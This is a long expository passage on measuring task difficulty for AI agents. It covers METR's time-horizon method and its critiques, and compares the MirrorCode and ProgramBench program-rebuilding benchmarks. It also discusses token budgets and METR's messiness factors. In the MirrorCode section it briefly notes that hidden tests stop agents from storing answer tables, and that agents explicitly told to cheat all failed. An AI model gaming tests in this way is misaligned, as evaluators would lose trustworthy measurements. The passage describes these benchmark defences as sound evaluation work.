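### How METR turns working time into a score

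METR's method is the best-known use of human completion time to measure how hard tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, a set of 170 software and research tasks. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four file names is a shell script. Another, which takes eight hours, is to write code that makes a trading simulator run thirty times faster on a graphics card.

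To measure how long people need for the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. It paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the short tasks. Across all the tasks, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

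The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow worker raises the figure less. When a task has no usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. It did this for 21 tasks in the first version of its task set. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29% of the 228 tasks in the later version.

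Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time of the task, h is a number fitted for each agent, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human time, and METR ignores how long the agent itself works. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

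By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months, and probably faster from 2024. This trend is relevant to premise 4, that the difficulty lasts. If it continues, a test author who doubles the human time of every task has to pay people for twice as many hours, and within seven months agents will do as well on the new set as they did on the old one.

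### Whose time counts

METR discards people's failed attempts, partly because people often fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI system, such as boredom. But more than half of the attempts at the longest tasks often fail, and the people who gave up might have needed much longer than those who finished. METR's estimates of how long people need for long tasks are therefore probably too low, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They also calculated a time horizon for the human workers, using the same method as for agents, and got about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay for up to eight hours on a task. They consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to an easier task.

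How well human time predicts AI difficulty also depends on how well the person knows the material. METR gave a few real programming jobs from one of its own projects to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One job was to write simple comments in ten files. A maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes, while three models from 2024 failed in all of about 30 runs. The models did surprisingly badly given the maintainer's time, but roughly as the contractors' times would predict. Human time therefore seems to predict an agent's success better when the person is as new to the work as the agent is, though the evidence comes from only a handful of jobs.

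Estimating how long people need adds another error. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, estimated how long each fix would take. When METR timed contractors on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes, the contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, which may explain much of the gap. METR bases its own estimates on better information, including trial runs and similar tasks that people had completed, but it still uses estimates instead of measured times for more than a quarter of its current set.

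### A flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

Despite these problems, human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole. In the first version, it accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success from task to task. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate naming a file from building a program. An author choosing between a five-minute task and a twenty-minute one needs to know whether the relation also holds over narrower ranges.

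Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether human time predicts difficulty for AI, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A task that only the strongest systems solve gets a high difficulty score, however long it takes people. They then plotted difficulty against human time and fitted a curve whose slope could vary, whereas METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

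The line was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. An author who stretches a 3-minute task to 25 minutes will barely make it harder.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the bent line by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. The bent line did better than the straight line on all twelve of their measures. Most of the gain came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The two lines nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch hardly changes the estimates for them.

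The flat stretch may partly reflect how people spend their time on short tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Much of the difference between a 5-minute and a 15-minute task may therefore be reading time, and AI systems read quickly. Nobody has tested this explanation.

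Another result suggests that METR's horizons may measure something other than human time. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each system an ability score that does not refer to minutes. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may be a good record of ability at software tasks even if some of its values in minutes are wrong. The analysis doesn't challenge the exponential growth the chart shows.

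Human time also leaves a lot unexplained about individual tasks. In METR's data, agents tend to solve a given task every time or never. If two-hour tasks were all equally hard for an agent with a two-hour horizon, it would instead succeed on about half of its runs at each one. All of a system's runs at a task had the same outcome for 83% of the pairs of a system and a task, compared with the roughly 60% that Nguyen and Fithian expected if human time alone set the chance of success. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to meaning that the agent can reliably do about half of the two-hour tasks, and human time does not show which half. METR's ratings of how messy each task is explain some of the remaining difference.

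### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of compounding errors to human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon:

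success = ½^(t/h)

This model has only one parameter per agent and makes a testable prediction. Success is 80% when t/h equals log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. The table compares the model with a METR curve that has the same horizon and a β of 1.

| Human time of the task | Success if the failure rate is constant | Success on METR's curve with β = 1 |
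|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 80% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 67% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 33% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter, so agents are less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on long ones than a constant rate implies.

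A common next step is the Weibull curve, which adds a second number that sets whether the risk rises or falls over time. A value of 1 means constant risk, and a value below 1 means the risk falls. Analyses of METR's data found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Those values imply 80% horizons about 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which fits the measurements. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), where he withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that the risk systematically declines during a task.

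If an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is unlikely to fail in the second, test authors add less and less difficulty by making tasks longer. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a horizon curve cannot show how the risk of failure changes within a task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks.

Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks are awkward for an agent and half suit it. Its chance of success halves with every 15 minutes of human time on the awkward tasks, and with every four hours on the others. The risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. Averaged over both kinds, the agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, 45% at one hour would mean 20% at two hours and 4% at four. The agent therefore appears to become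 less likely to fail as it goes on, but only because it already fails nearly all the awkward tasks at one hour, so its successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from those that suit it.

Zhao proves more generally that any METR curve with a β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk, or from tasks on which the risk rises. The β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is in Kwa and colleagues' paper. The measured ratios therefore rule out Ord's original model, in which all tasks share one rate, but they don't show that the risk declines within a task.

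### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once gives information that the curve lacks. In the example with awkward and suitable tasks, an agent has a 45% chance of succeeding in both of two separate runs at a 30-minute task, the same as its chance in one run at an hour-long task. The two chances are equal whenever the risk of failure is constant within each task. If the risk rises as the agent works, it is less likely to succeed in one long run than in both short ones, and if the risk falls, it is more likely to.

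One analysis that Zhao cites compared the horizon for a single run with the horizon at which four runs all succeed. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the second horizon would be four times shorter. It was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that the risk rises as the task goes on.

Zhao's own estimates from METR's data mostly point the same way. No model clearly showed a falling risk, and in the main analysis, all five leading models in METR's older data and nine of the ten in the newer data clearly showed a rising one. The finding for the newer data is fragile, because when Zhao separated the tasks that people had been timed on from those with estimated times, no leading model showed a clear rise in either group. The smaller groups and the mixing of two kinds of human time may each explain part of this.

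The method also assumes that the mix of awkward and suitable tasks is the same at every length, and that runs of the same task are independent. If something made the runs of a task succeed or fail together, such as a shared fault in the computing environment, the risk could seem to rise when it doesn't. Zhao tried to limit this problem by comparing runs launched at different times. The result held for all five models in the older data, but for only three of the five that could be tested in the newer data.

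Even a clear link between human time and agent failure would have two possible explanations. Agents might become more likely to fail as they work, for example because mistakes pile up. Or a task that takes a person two hours might be more than twice as demanding for an agent as one that takes an hour. To tell these apart, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths, for example by ending it at the points people reach after one, two and four hours. Sinha and colleagues' test with the dictionary and the running total varied the length of one task, and accuracy per turn fell as it went on. That supports the first explanation for a very artificial task, but METR's tasks have not been tested this way.

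### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly programming and machine learning, where agents work with text and can run code to see what happens. Human time seems to predict difficulty less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried to repeat its analysis on tasks that involve understanding videos, human time and AI success were only weakly related. They also cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues (2026) for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that in robotics, too, something other than human time might be a better guide to difficulty.

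Office work is a good place to look for exceptions because much of it involves clicking through programs with visual interfaces designed for people. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. In one, the agent files an expenses claim by combining receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email may change the requirements halfway through. The typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the test, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

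The researchers sorted the tasks by estimated human time and by the average score of five models, with partial credit. They called a task easy for people if it took less than 30 minutes and hard if it took more than two hours. A task was easy for agents if the average score was above 70% and hard if below 30%.

| Difficulty for people | Hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 44.4% |
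| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 57.4% |
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 76.3% |

Longer tasks were more often hard for agents, so the time people need partly predicts difficulty. But of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour, agents found 44.4% hard and only 11.1% easy. One cause of the difficulty is a pop-up window that moves around the screen of a travel site. A person closes it easily, but the agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there after the window has moved.

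The 44.4% figure is less reliable than it looks. Judging by the percentages, only nine of the 108 tasks counted as easy for people, so the figure would represent just four tasks. The five models also include weak ones, which lowers the average scores and makes it harder for a task to count as easy for agents. The pop-up example is more persuasive than the percentage because it shows why an agent can fail a task that takes a person seconds.

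The time people needed predicted AI success better on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that took people under 45 minutes. No plotted model fully completed more than 10% of tasks that took 137 to 163 minutes, and none fully completed a longer task. The drop to zero partly reflects strict scoring, since models still earned substantial partial credit on the longest tasks.

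The time a person needs for a task also doesn't reflect how much harm a single mistake can do. Kwa and colleagues give the example of chess, in which one blunder can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning. A programming task of the same length is usually more forgiving, because the programmer can undo a mistake. Very few of METR's tasks have such severe consequences for single errors, partly because people would fail them more often and timing people would cost more. An author who uses METR's results to set the difficulty of such tasks by human time would probably underestimate how often agents fail.

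### Why the measure weakens above 16 hours

METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by May 2026 the strongest models had reached that range. To show that an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours, researchers need many tasks of about that length, and the agent has to fail roughly half of them. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and few of its tasks are close to that length. The human times for these tasks are also the least certain, because so many people fail to finish them.

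When a test has few tasks that a strong agent fails, the estimate of the agent's time horizon depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose an agent completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and the test has no tasks much longer than that. If the failure rate is constant, its 50% horizon is about 25 hours. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found, the 50% horizon is between 32 and 48 hours. The same result can therefore give horizons that differ by almost a factor of two.

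Writing longer tasks would help, but each timed attempt takes a skilled person days, and a program often cannot judge whether a large, realistic job was done well. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight line relating human time to difficulty continues beyond the current tasks. It could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. A forty-hour task would then be barely harder for an agent than a twenty-hour one, but paying a person to attempt it would cost twice as much.

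## How the amount of material makes a task hard

Suppose an assistant has to put 500 customer addresses from one spreadsheet into the same format. The task is long because it has hundreds of steps, but it involves little material. Now suppose a customer of an online shop complains that her bill is a cent too high. The repair is short because it changes only one line of code, but it is large in scale because the assistant has to find that line among a million others.

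A million lines is far more than a model can read at once, so the agent has to choose what to open. At roughly ten tokens a line (a token is a word or a piece of one), a million lines is about ten million tokens, and some leading models of early 2026 had context windows of 200,000 tokens.

### What scale demands of an agent

The faulty line is hard to find when nothing distinctive points to it, for instance because the word "total" appears in 4,000 lines and six different functions round prices. If the wrong bill came with a distinctive error message, a text search would find the line as easily in a million lines as in a thousand. Padding a project with unrelated code therefore probably doesn't make the task much harder for an agent that can search.

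The agent may also have to combine facts that lie far apart. The shop might round prices in one file, set tax rates in another and convert currencies in a third, so that the extra cent appears only when a foreign customer buys a taxed item. The GraphWalks test measures this ability on its own. The prompt lists links between points with meaningless names, and the model has to say which points lie a given number of steps from a starting point. Each step is trivial, but the next link may be anywhere in the text. An agent with a command line could write a few lines of code to follow the links, so GraphWalks scores are better evidence of how well a model works without tools than of how well an agent repairs a large program.

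The repair also has to leave the rest of the shop working. The rounding function may also feed the monthly tax report, which relies on the old behaviour. Agents on SWE-Milestone failed in this way, breaking more and more of what had worked as they added features. SWE-EVO sets a similar task at the scale of a software release. The agent receives a project's release notes and has to update the code to the next version while the older tests still pass.

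Snorkel AI publishes results for SlopCodeBench, which measures how code degrades as AI systems work on it. The benchmark scores systems at 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. On its strict measure, GPT-6 Astra solved 16% of the checkpoints and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14%. On its "core" measure, they solved 69% and 74%. Agents usually get the main functionality right but fail on something else. The gap between the two measures may come from neglected special cases as well as from damage to older code.

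### How MirrorCode turns size into a dial

Scale appeals to test authors because they might be able to adjust it. Adamczewski, who leads the work on MirrorCode, wanted a kind of task whose difficulty he could raise by orders of magnitude without changing the set-up. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, does this by asking an agent to rebuild an existing program. The 25 command-line programs range from small Unix utilities to programming language interpreters.

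The agent gets the program's documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but can't read. A calendar program, for example, may print September 1752 without the eleven days that Britain skipped when it changed calendars, and the agent's version has to skip them too. Without internet access or the source code, the agent has to work out a structure for the whole program rather than translate the original piece by piece.

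Epoch AI then compares the copy's output with the original's on hundreds or thousands of test inputs. The copy counts as a solution only if its output matches exactly on every test. The agent can run most of the tests as often as it likes while it works, but an average of 34% stay hidden. Without hidden tests, an agent could store a table of the expected answers instead of writing a real program. Scoring also happens in a separate environment that lacks the original program, so a copy that calls the original fails. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

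These runs are much too long to fit in a context window, so the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it going) uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary.

The design has a big economic advantage over tasks that professionals write, because the program already exists and its behaviour is the answer key. An author can make a harder task by picking a bigger program. In principle, the programs can range from ten-line utilities to software with tens of millions of lines.

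Program size is only a rough way to control difficulty, though. Among the targets listed in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), the evolutionary-tree toolkit gotree has 16,000 lines, Apple's configuration language Pkl has 61,000, and qsv_select, which selects and reorders table columns, has 87,000. Reordering columns is surely not five times the work of building the toolkit, so much of that code probably has little to do with the task. The targets that gave agents the most trouble were ruff (which checks and formats Python code), a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. At least the last two could be hard for reasons other than size, including the specialist knowledge this approach was meant to avoid.

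MirrorCode also differs from the one-line repair because the agent starts with an empty folder. It has to search the behaviour of the original program, and it must avoid breaking a large body of code that it wrote itself.

### What the models rebuilt

Epoch AI and METR published the full benchmark in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, as The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports. Models that failed to rebuild a program usually still passed at least 90% of its tests. Across all models and attempts, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect copy, and four more had a copy that passed over 99% of the tests.

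The best-known result is Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, a program with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. *MirrorCode*, Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, estimates that the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI help. A footnote adds that the best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rare case in a command for date annotations. Gotree is therefore unsolved under the benchmark's rule. Epoch AI reasonably calls the copy near-perfect, but the result shows how much the pass mark matters when a program has thousands of tests.

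The human times are guesses. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski calls his own figure for a program of similar size "extremely speculative". Nobody timed an engineer on gotree, and at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, 2 to 17 weeks of full-time work would cost between $4,000 and $34,000 for a single attempt. In April, Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results in *MirrorCode* as evidence that AI can do some "weeks-long" coding tasks. The evidence that agents can rebuild a 16,000-line program is good, but the estimate of how many weeks a person would need could be wrong by a factor of several, since its range spans a factor of more than eight.

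Reports differ on whether any model rebuilt one of the largest programs. The Decoder writes that no model rebuilt any program in the benchmark's "large" group, but Clark quotes the researchers as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt Pkl. Both can be true if its copy of Pkl, like the copy of gotree, failed one or two tests. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

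All the programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. It may still have helped, as Epoch AI concedes, but these results don't measure how much. Some copies had to be written in Ada, a language with little public code, which makes it harder for a model to simply reproduce code from memory.

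A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raised a different objection, that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture. On this view, an agent can split a large program into small pieces of a kind that is common in its training data. Gotree looks more like 40 small jobs than one big one, since its 16,000 lines are spread over 40 commands, or about 400 lines per command. If the objection is right, larger programs in MirrorCode mostly add stages without increasing dependency depth (the longest chain of stages that build on each other). An interpreter is a better test of depth, because a mistake in how it reads a program affects everything it does afterwards. That would make the failures on the largest programs more informative than the success with gotree, though no one has measured the depth of either.

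### Why ProgramBench gave the opposite answer

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task nearly identical to MirrorCode's. It came out in May 2026, between MirrorCode's preliminary results and its full release. The team, mostly from Meta, had AI agents turn 200 open-source projects into rebuilding tasks and write about 249,000 tests for them. Nine models attempted every program, and none of the 1,800 runs produced a copy that passed all the tests. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

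The same model thus solved 56% of one benchmark and nothing in the other.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Needed for a solution | Every test passed | Every test passed |
| Tests the agent can run | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit per attempt in the published study | 1 billion tokens, with a separate budget for the largest programs; no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
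| Opus 4.7's solve rate | 56% | 0% |

Neither size nor the pass mark explains the difference. Half of ProgramBench's programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, which is about half the size of gotree, and the pass mark is the same in both cases. The pass mark does explain how agents can score zero while making a lot of progress. The typical ProgramBench program has 770 tests, and a copy that passes 769 of them scores the same as one that won't start.

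Visible tests are a likelier cause. Suppose an agent's first draft would fail 60 of 1,000 tests. In MirrorCode, the agent can see about 40 of those failures, and fixing them will also fix many of the 20 hidden ones because they come from the same faults. In ProgramBench, the agent can still compare its copy with the original on any input it likes, but it has to think of the input first. This is again the effect of a check on error rates, since an agent can repair only the mistakes it finds out about.

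Spending also differed, with Opus 4.7 using $3.81 per program on ProgramBench against $251 for gotree. Yang and colleagues argue that their limits didn't hold the models back, because agents stopped on their own in 98% of runs. This shows that agents rarely reached the limits, but it doesn't show that they had done all they could or that the programs were too hard for them. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands, and in about 40% of its runs it never went back to change a file it had written.

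An experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute supports this reading. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let agents continue after their first answer and submit up to 999 answers in a single run. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real changes to existing software, the share of tasks solved rose by 12.7 percentage points when the agents weren't told whether an answer was right and by 16.0 points when they were, which shows that agents often stop before they have to.

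Some ProgramBench tasks may also be unfair. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 and found no test that used a command missing from the program's documentation. But the tests for Seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, cover two commands, hrum and kfreq, that neither the documentation nor the program's help text reveals, according to the essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* This example casts doubt on the audit, but one unfair task wouldn't explain all 200 failures.

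Several of these causes may contribute to the difference. Hiding the visible tests in MirrorCode, or adding some to ProgramBench, would show how much visible tests matter, and giving ProgramBench agents a reason to continue would show how much spending matters. The score of zero ended six days after the date on the ProgramBench paper, when GPT-5.5 solved one program, as Lieret reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026). The model wrote its copy in C at one setting for how long it reasons and in Python at another.

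A safety team would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two benchmarks about whether a model could build a sizeable program alone. MirrorCode's preliminary results, from April 2026, showed agents doing so, but a month later the team could have cited ProgramBench's 0% as evidence that no model could.

NL2Repo-Bench gives the agent another kind of specification, a written description of a whole software project. The agent creates the files and folders itself, but Yang and colleagues object that the description already fixes much of the design, down to the names of the classes and functions. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a best score of 42.7% in April 2026, by the Chinese model GLM-5.1. Only five models had scores in that listing, so it is weak evidence of what the best models could do then.

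### Do exactly specified tasks yield to more computation?

Adamczewski meant MirrorCode to be very hard, but models saturated many of its early tasks before the release, which he thinks happened because the tasks are so precisely specified. The agent knows exactly what the program should print for any input, so it can measure its progress, and compaction lets it keep working for many times the length of its context window. His best guess was that with enough tokens, agents could rebuild every program up to about 100,000 lines. At the time, the best systems were still failing on Pkl with up to a billion tokens. Opus 4.7 has since produced a perfect or nearly perfect copy of Pkl, which fits his guess, although the success may be due to newer models rather than extra tokens.

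McFadyen and colleagues tested whether bigger token budgets help in general by running six models from 2025 and 2026 on five benchmarks, with budgets well above the usual ones. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and HealthBench consists of medical conversations. The last column of the table divides each gain by the size of the budget increase, assuming that every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points.

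| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested budget, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

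McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little to gain beyond their usual budgets. For TerminalBench, this mostly reflects how small the budget increase was. Its gain per tenfold increase is not far from FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The estimate per tenfold increase is imprecise, since the spread the researchers give for the 1.3-point gain would allow 2 to 16 points.

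SWE-Bench Pro is harder to reconcile with the view that more computation can overcome a task's difficulty, because nearly doubling the token budget did almost nothing. It is also the closest of the five to the billing repair, since its agents work inside code that somebody else wrote. One explanation for the result is that a bug description defines the goal less precisely than a program the agent can run and copy, so the agent doesn't know how to use the extra tokens. The result doesn't rule out gains at much larger budgets. MirrorCode's smaller budget of a billion tokens is 33 times the largest that McFadyen and colleagues used on SWE-Bench Pro.

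An exact specification doesn't guarantee steady progress. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. He ended the experiment after spending up to $20,000 on computation. Adamczewski's tentative impression is that Carlini stopped because the work was stagnating and the agents introduced new bugs when they tried to make the compiled code faster. If so, the agents' own program had become a large body of material that they could not change safely.

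Newer models also got more out of large budgets than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A benchmark that keeps the same small budget from year to year will therefore increasingly understate what new models can do. This may partly explain why hard tests seem to stay hard.

### How long a bigger task stays hard, and what it costs

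Premise 4 is that the difficulty lasts long enough to justify its cost. MirrorCode is a partial test of this, because its public ranking has already moved to larger programs. According to Epoch AI, the leading models of mid-2025 would have scored about 30% and managed only simple programs such as a calendar utility. A year later the best score was 56%, and all the models tested reliably rebuilt the small programs. Epoch AI now leaves those out of its public ranking, which covers 15 medium and large programs in two languages each, so scores on that ranking are not comparable with the 56%. Larger programs did stay unsolved for longer, but the small ones stayed hard for about a year at most.

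Tests can still move to larger programs. The largest project in ProgramBench has 2.7 million lines, and Adamczewski mentions the Linux kernel. The cost of running the test is a more serious limit. Many coding benchmarks cost $1 to $10 per task, while Epoch AI's ranking allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days, and runs 30 tasks three times each. Testing one model would cost about $23,000 if every attempt cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 if every attempt cost as much as the 19-day run. The 19-day run would also have exceeded the time limit, so the ranking can't measure what an agent achieves after seven days.

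Time may be a tighter constraint than money. At gotree's rate, an attempt at a program of ten million lines would cost about $157,000 and take a year. If METR's trend held, agents' time horizons would more than triple during that year, and the model's developer would have replaced it long before the test ended. A team of agents could work faster, but large programs could take longer per line than small ones. Prices don't reliably fall either. The Decoder reports that on the same MirrorCode tasks, Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1, but GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

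MirrorCode remains useful to a buyer who wants to know what an AI system can build, even as models catch up with it, because learning that a working toolkit costs $251 is useful in itself. A safety team needs a task that next year's model will still fail, and size helps less with that because the largest programs a team can afford to test are not much larger than those agents already rebuild. The team could make the tasks harder by hiding all the tests, as ProgramBench does, but it would then have to make sure that the documentation and the running program reveal everything the tests check. MirrorCode avoids much of that problem by showing the agent exactly what counts as correct, but this also lets the agent keep correcting itself until the program works.

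## How ambiguity and mess make a task hard

An agent working on MirrorCode can run the original program to see exactly what its copy should print. Most jobs have no such reference to check against. For example, the owner of a small firm might write to her bookkeeper, "Please sort out the supplier payments before I'm back on Monday." The work needs no specialist knowledge and takes perhaps an hour, but it can be messy in five ways.

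The goal of a task may be unclear. An instruction to "sort out" the bills could mean paying everything that is due or drawing up a list for the owner to approve. An agent that guesses the owner's meaning correctly 70% of the time will do the job properly at most 70% of the time, however accurate its arithmetic is.

The sources may conflict. For example, a supplier's contract allows 30 days to pay, but an email from last spring extends this to 45. An agent that reads only the contract will find a definite answer and no sign that it is out of date.

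The bookkeeper may also need context that nobody mentioned. For example, the firm may be withholding money from a builder because of a dispute that is recorded only in a chat thread. The agent has to suspect that something is missing, whereas an agent looking for one faulty line among a million at least knows there is a fault to find.

Feedback may come late or never. If the bookkeeper applies the wrong tax rate, she may not find out until the tax office writes a year later. Some actions also cannot be undone. If she sends a payment to an account that the supplier no longer controls, the money may be impossible to recover.

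In the formula for checks and repairs, an agent's remaining error rate is e × (1 − c × r). Late feedback lowers c, the chance of catching an error in time, and irreversible actions lower r, the chance of repairing it. For the hundred renames with a 1% error rate, good tests and reliable repairs gave a 90% chance of a perfect job. That chance falls to 58% if half of the errors the agent catches cannot be repaired, and to 37% if no feedback arrives until the end. The other three kinds of mess raise e, the error rate before any repairs. The agent's own checks also miss the resulting errors, because an agent that has misunderstood the goal checks its work against the wrong goal.

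### METR's sixteen factors

Kwa and colleagues scored how messy METR's longer software and research tasks were. Two contractors and a researcher checked each task against 16 factors and gave it a point for each one it had. A task gets a point, for example, if the agent has no ready way to check its answer along the way, if the agent needs information it couldn't have known in advance, or if a fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that can't be undone. Other factors include an opponent that exploits weak play, an environment that changes even while the agent does nothing, and effects that the agent can't easily trace to its own actions.

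The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and the messiness score accounted for a quarter of the variation that length didn't explain (R² = 0.25). This supports premise 2, since hardly any of the factors involve specialist knowledge, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because they expected them to trouble the agents of the time, so the effect is probably exaggerated, and they expect the score to predict less well for much later models. All factors also count equally, so the lack of an answer check adds as much to the score as a requirement that the agent improve its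 own abilities. The same rate of decline can't hold for the messiest work. A research paper with 12 points would be about nine points messier than the average task, which would lower the success rate by about 70 of the 100 possible percentage points.

Mess did not slow the agents' progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points, on messier and cleaner tasks alike. That is about 1.4 percentage points a month, and at that rate one extra point of messiness set agents back by very roughly six months. For premise 4, the claim that the difficulty lasts, this means a messy task stays hard for longer only because agents start further behind on it.

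Mess that slows people down can make a task easier for an AI system. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of papers, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the instructions. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of runs instead of 34%. The original instructions had mentioned "the AR report". o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the report was actually called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. There were only about a hundred runs, so some of the gain may be luck, but o1's search behavior in the transcripts is a believable explanation.

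The transcripts also show how agents handled missing context. In one task, the instructions pointed to a file that documents a programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. The agents used models from early 2025 or before.

### Work that passes the tests but isn't usable

One of METR's factors is a requirement that the instructions never state but that anyone using the result would expect. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined how much such requirements matter in programming. METR gave 18 real requests from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each request had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR scored the results with automated tests written by the human developers, then reviewed a sample by hand to see whether the project could adopt the change as is.

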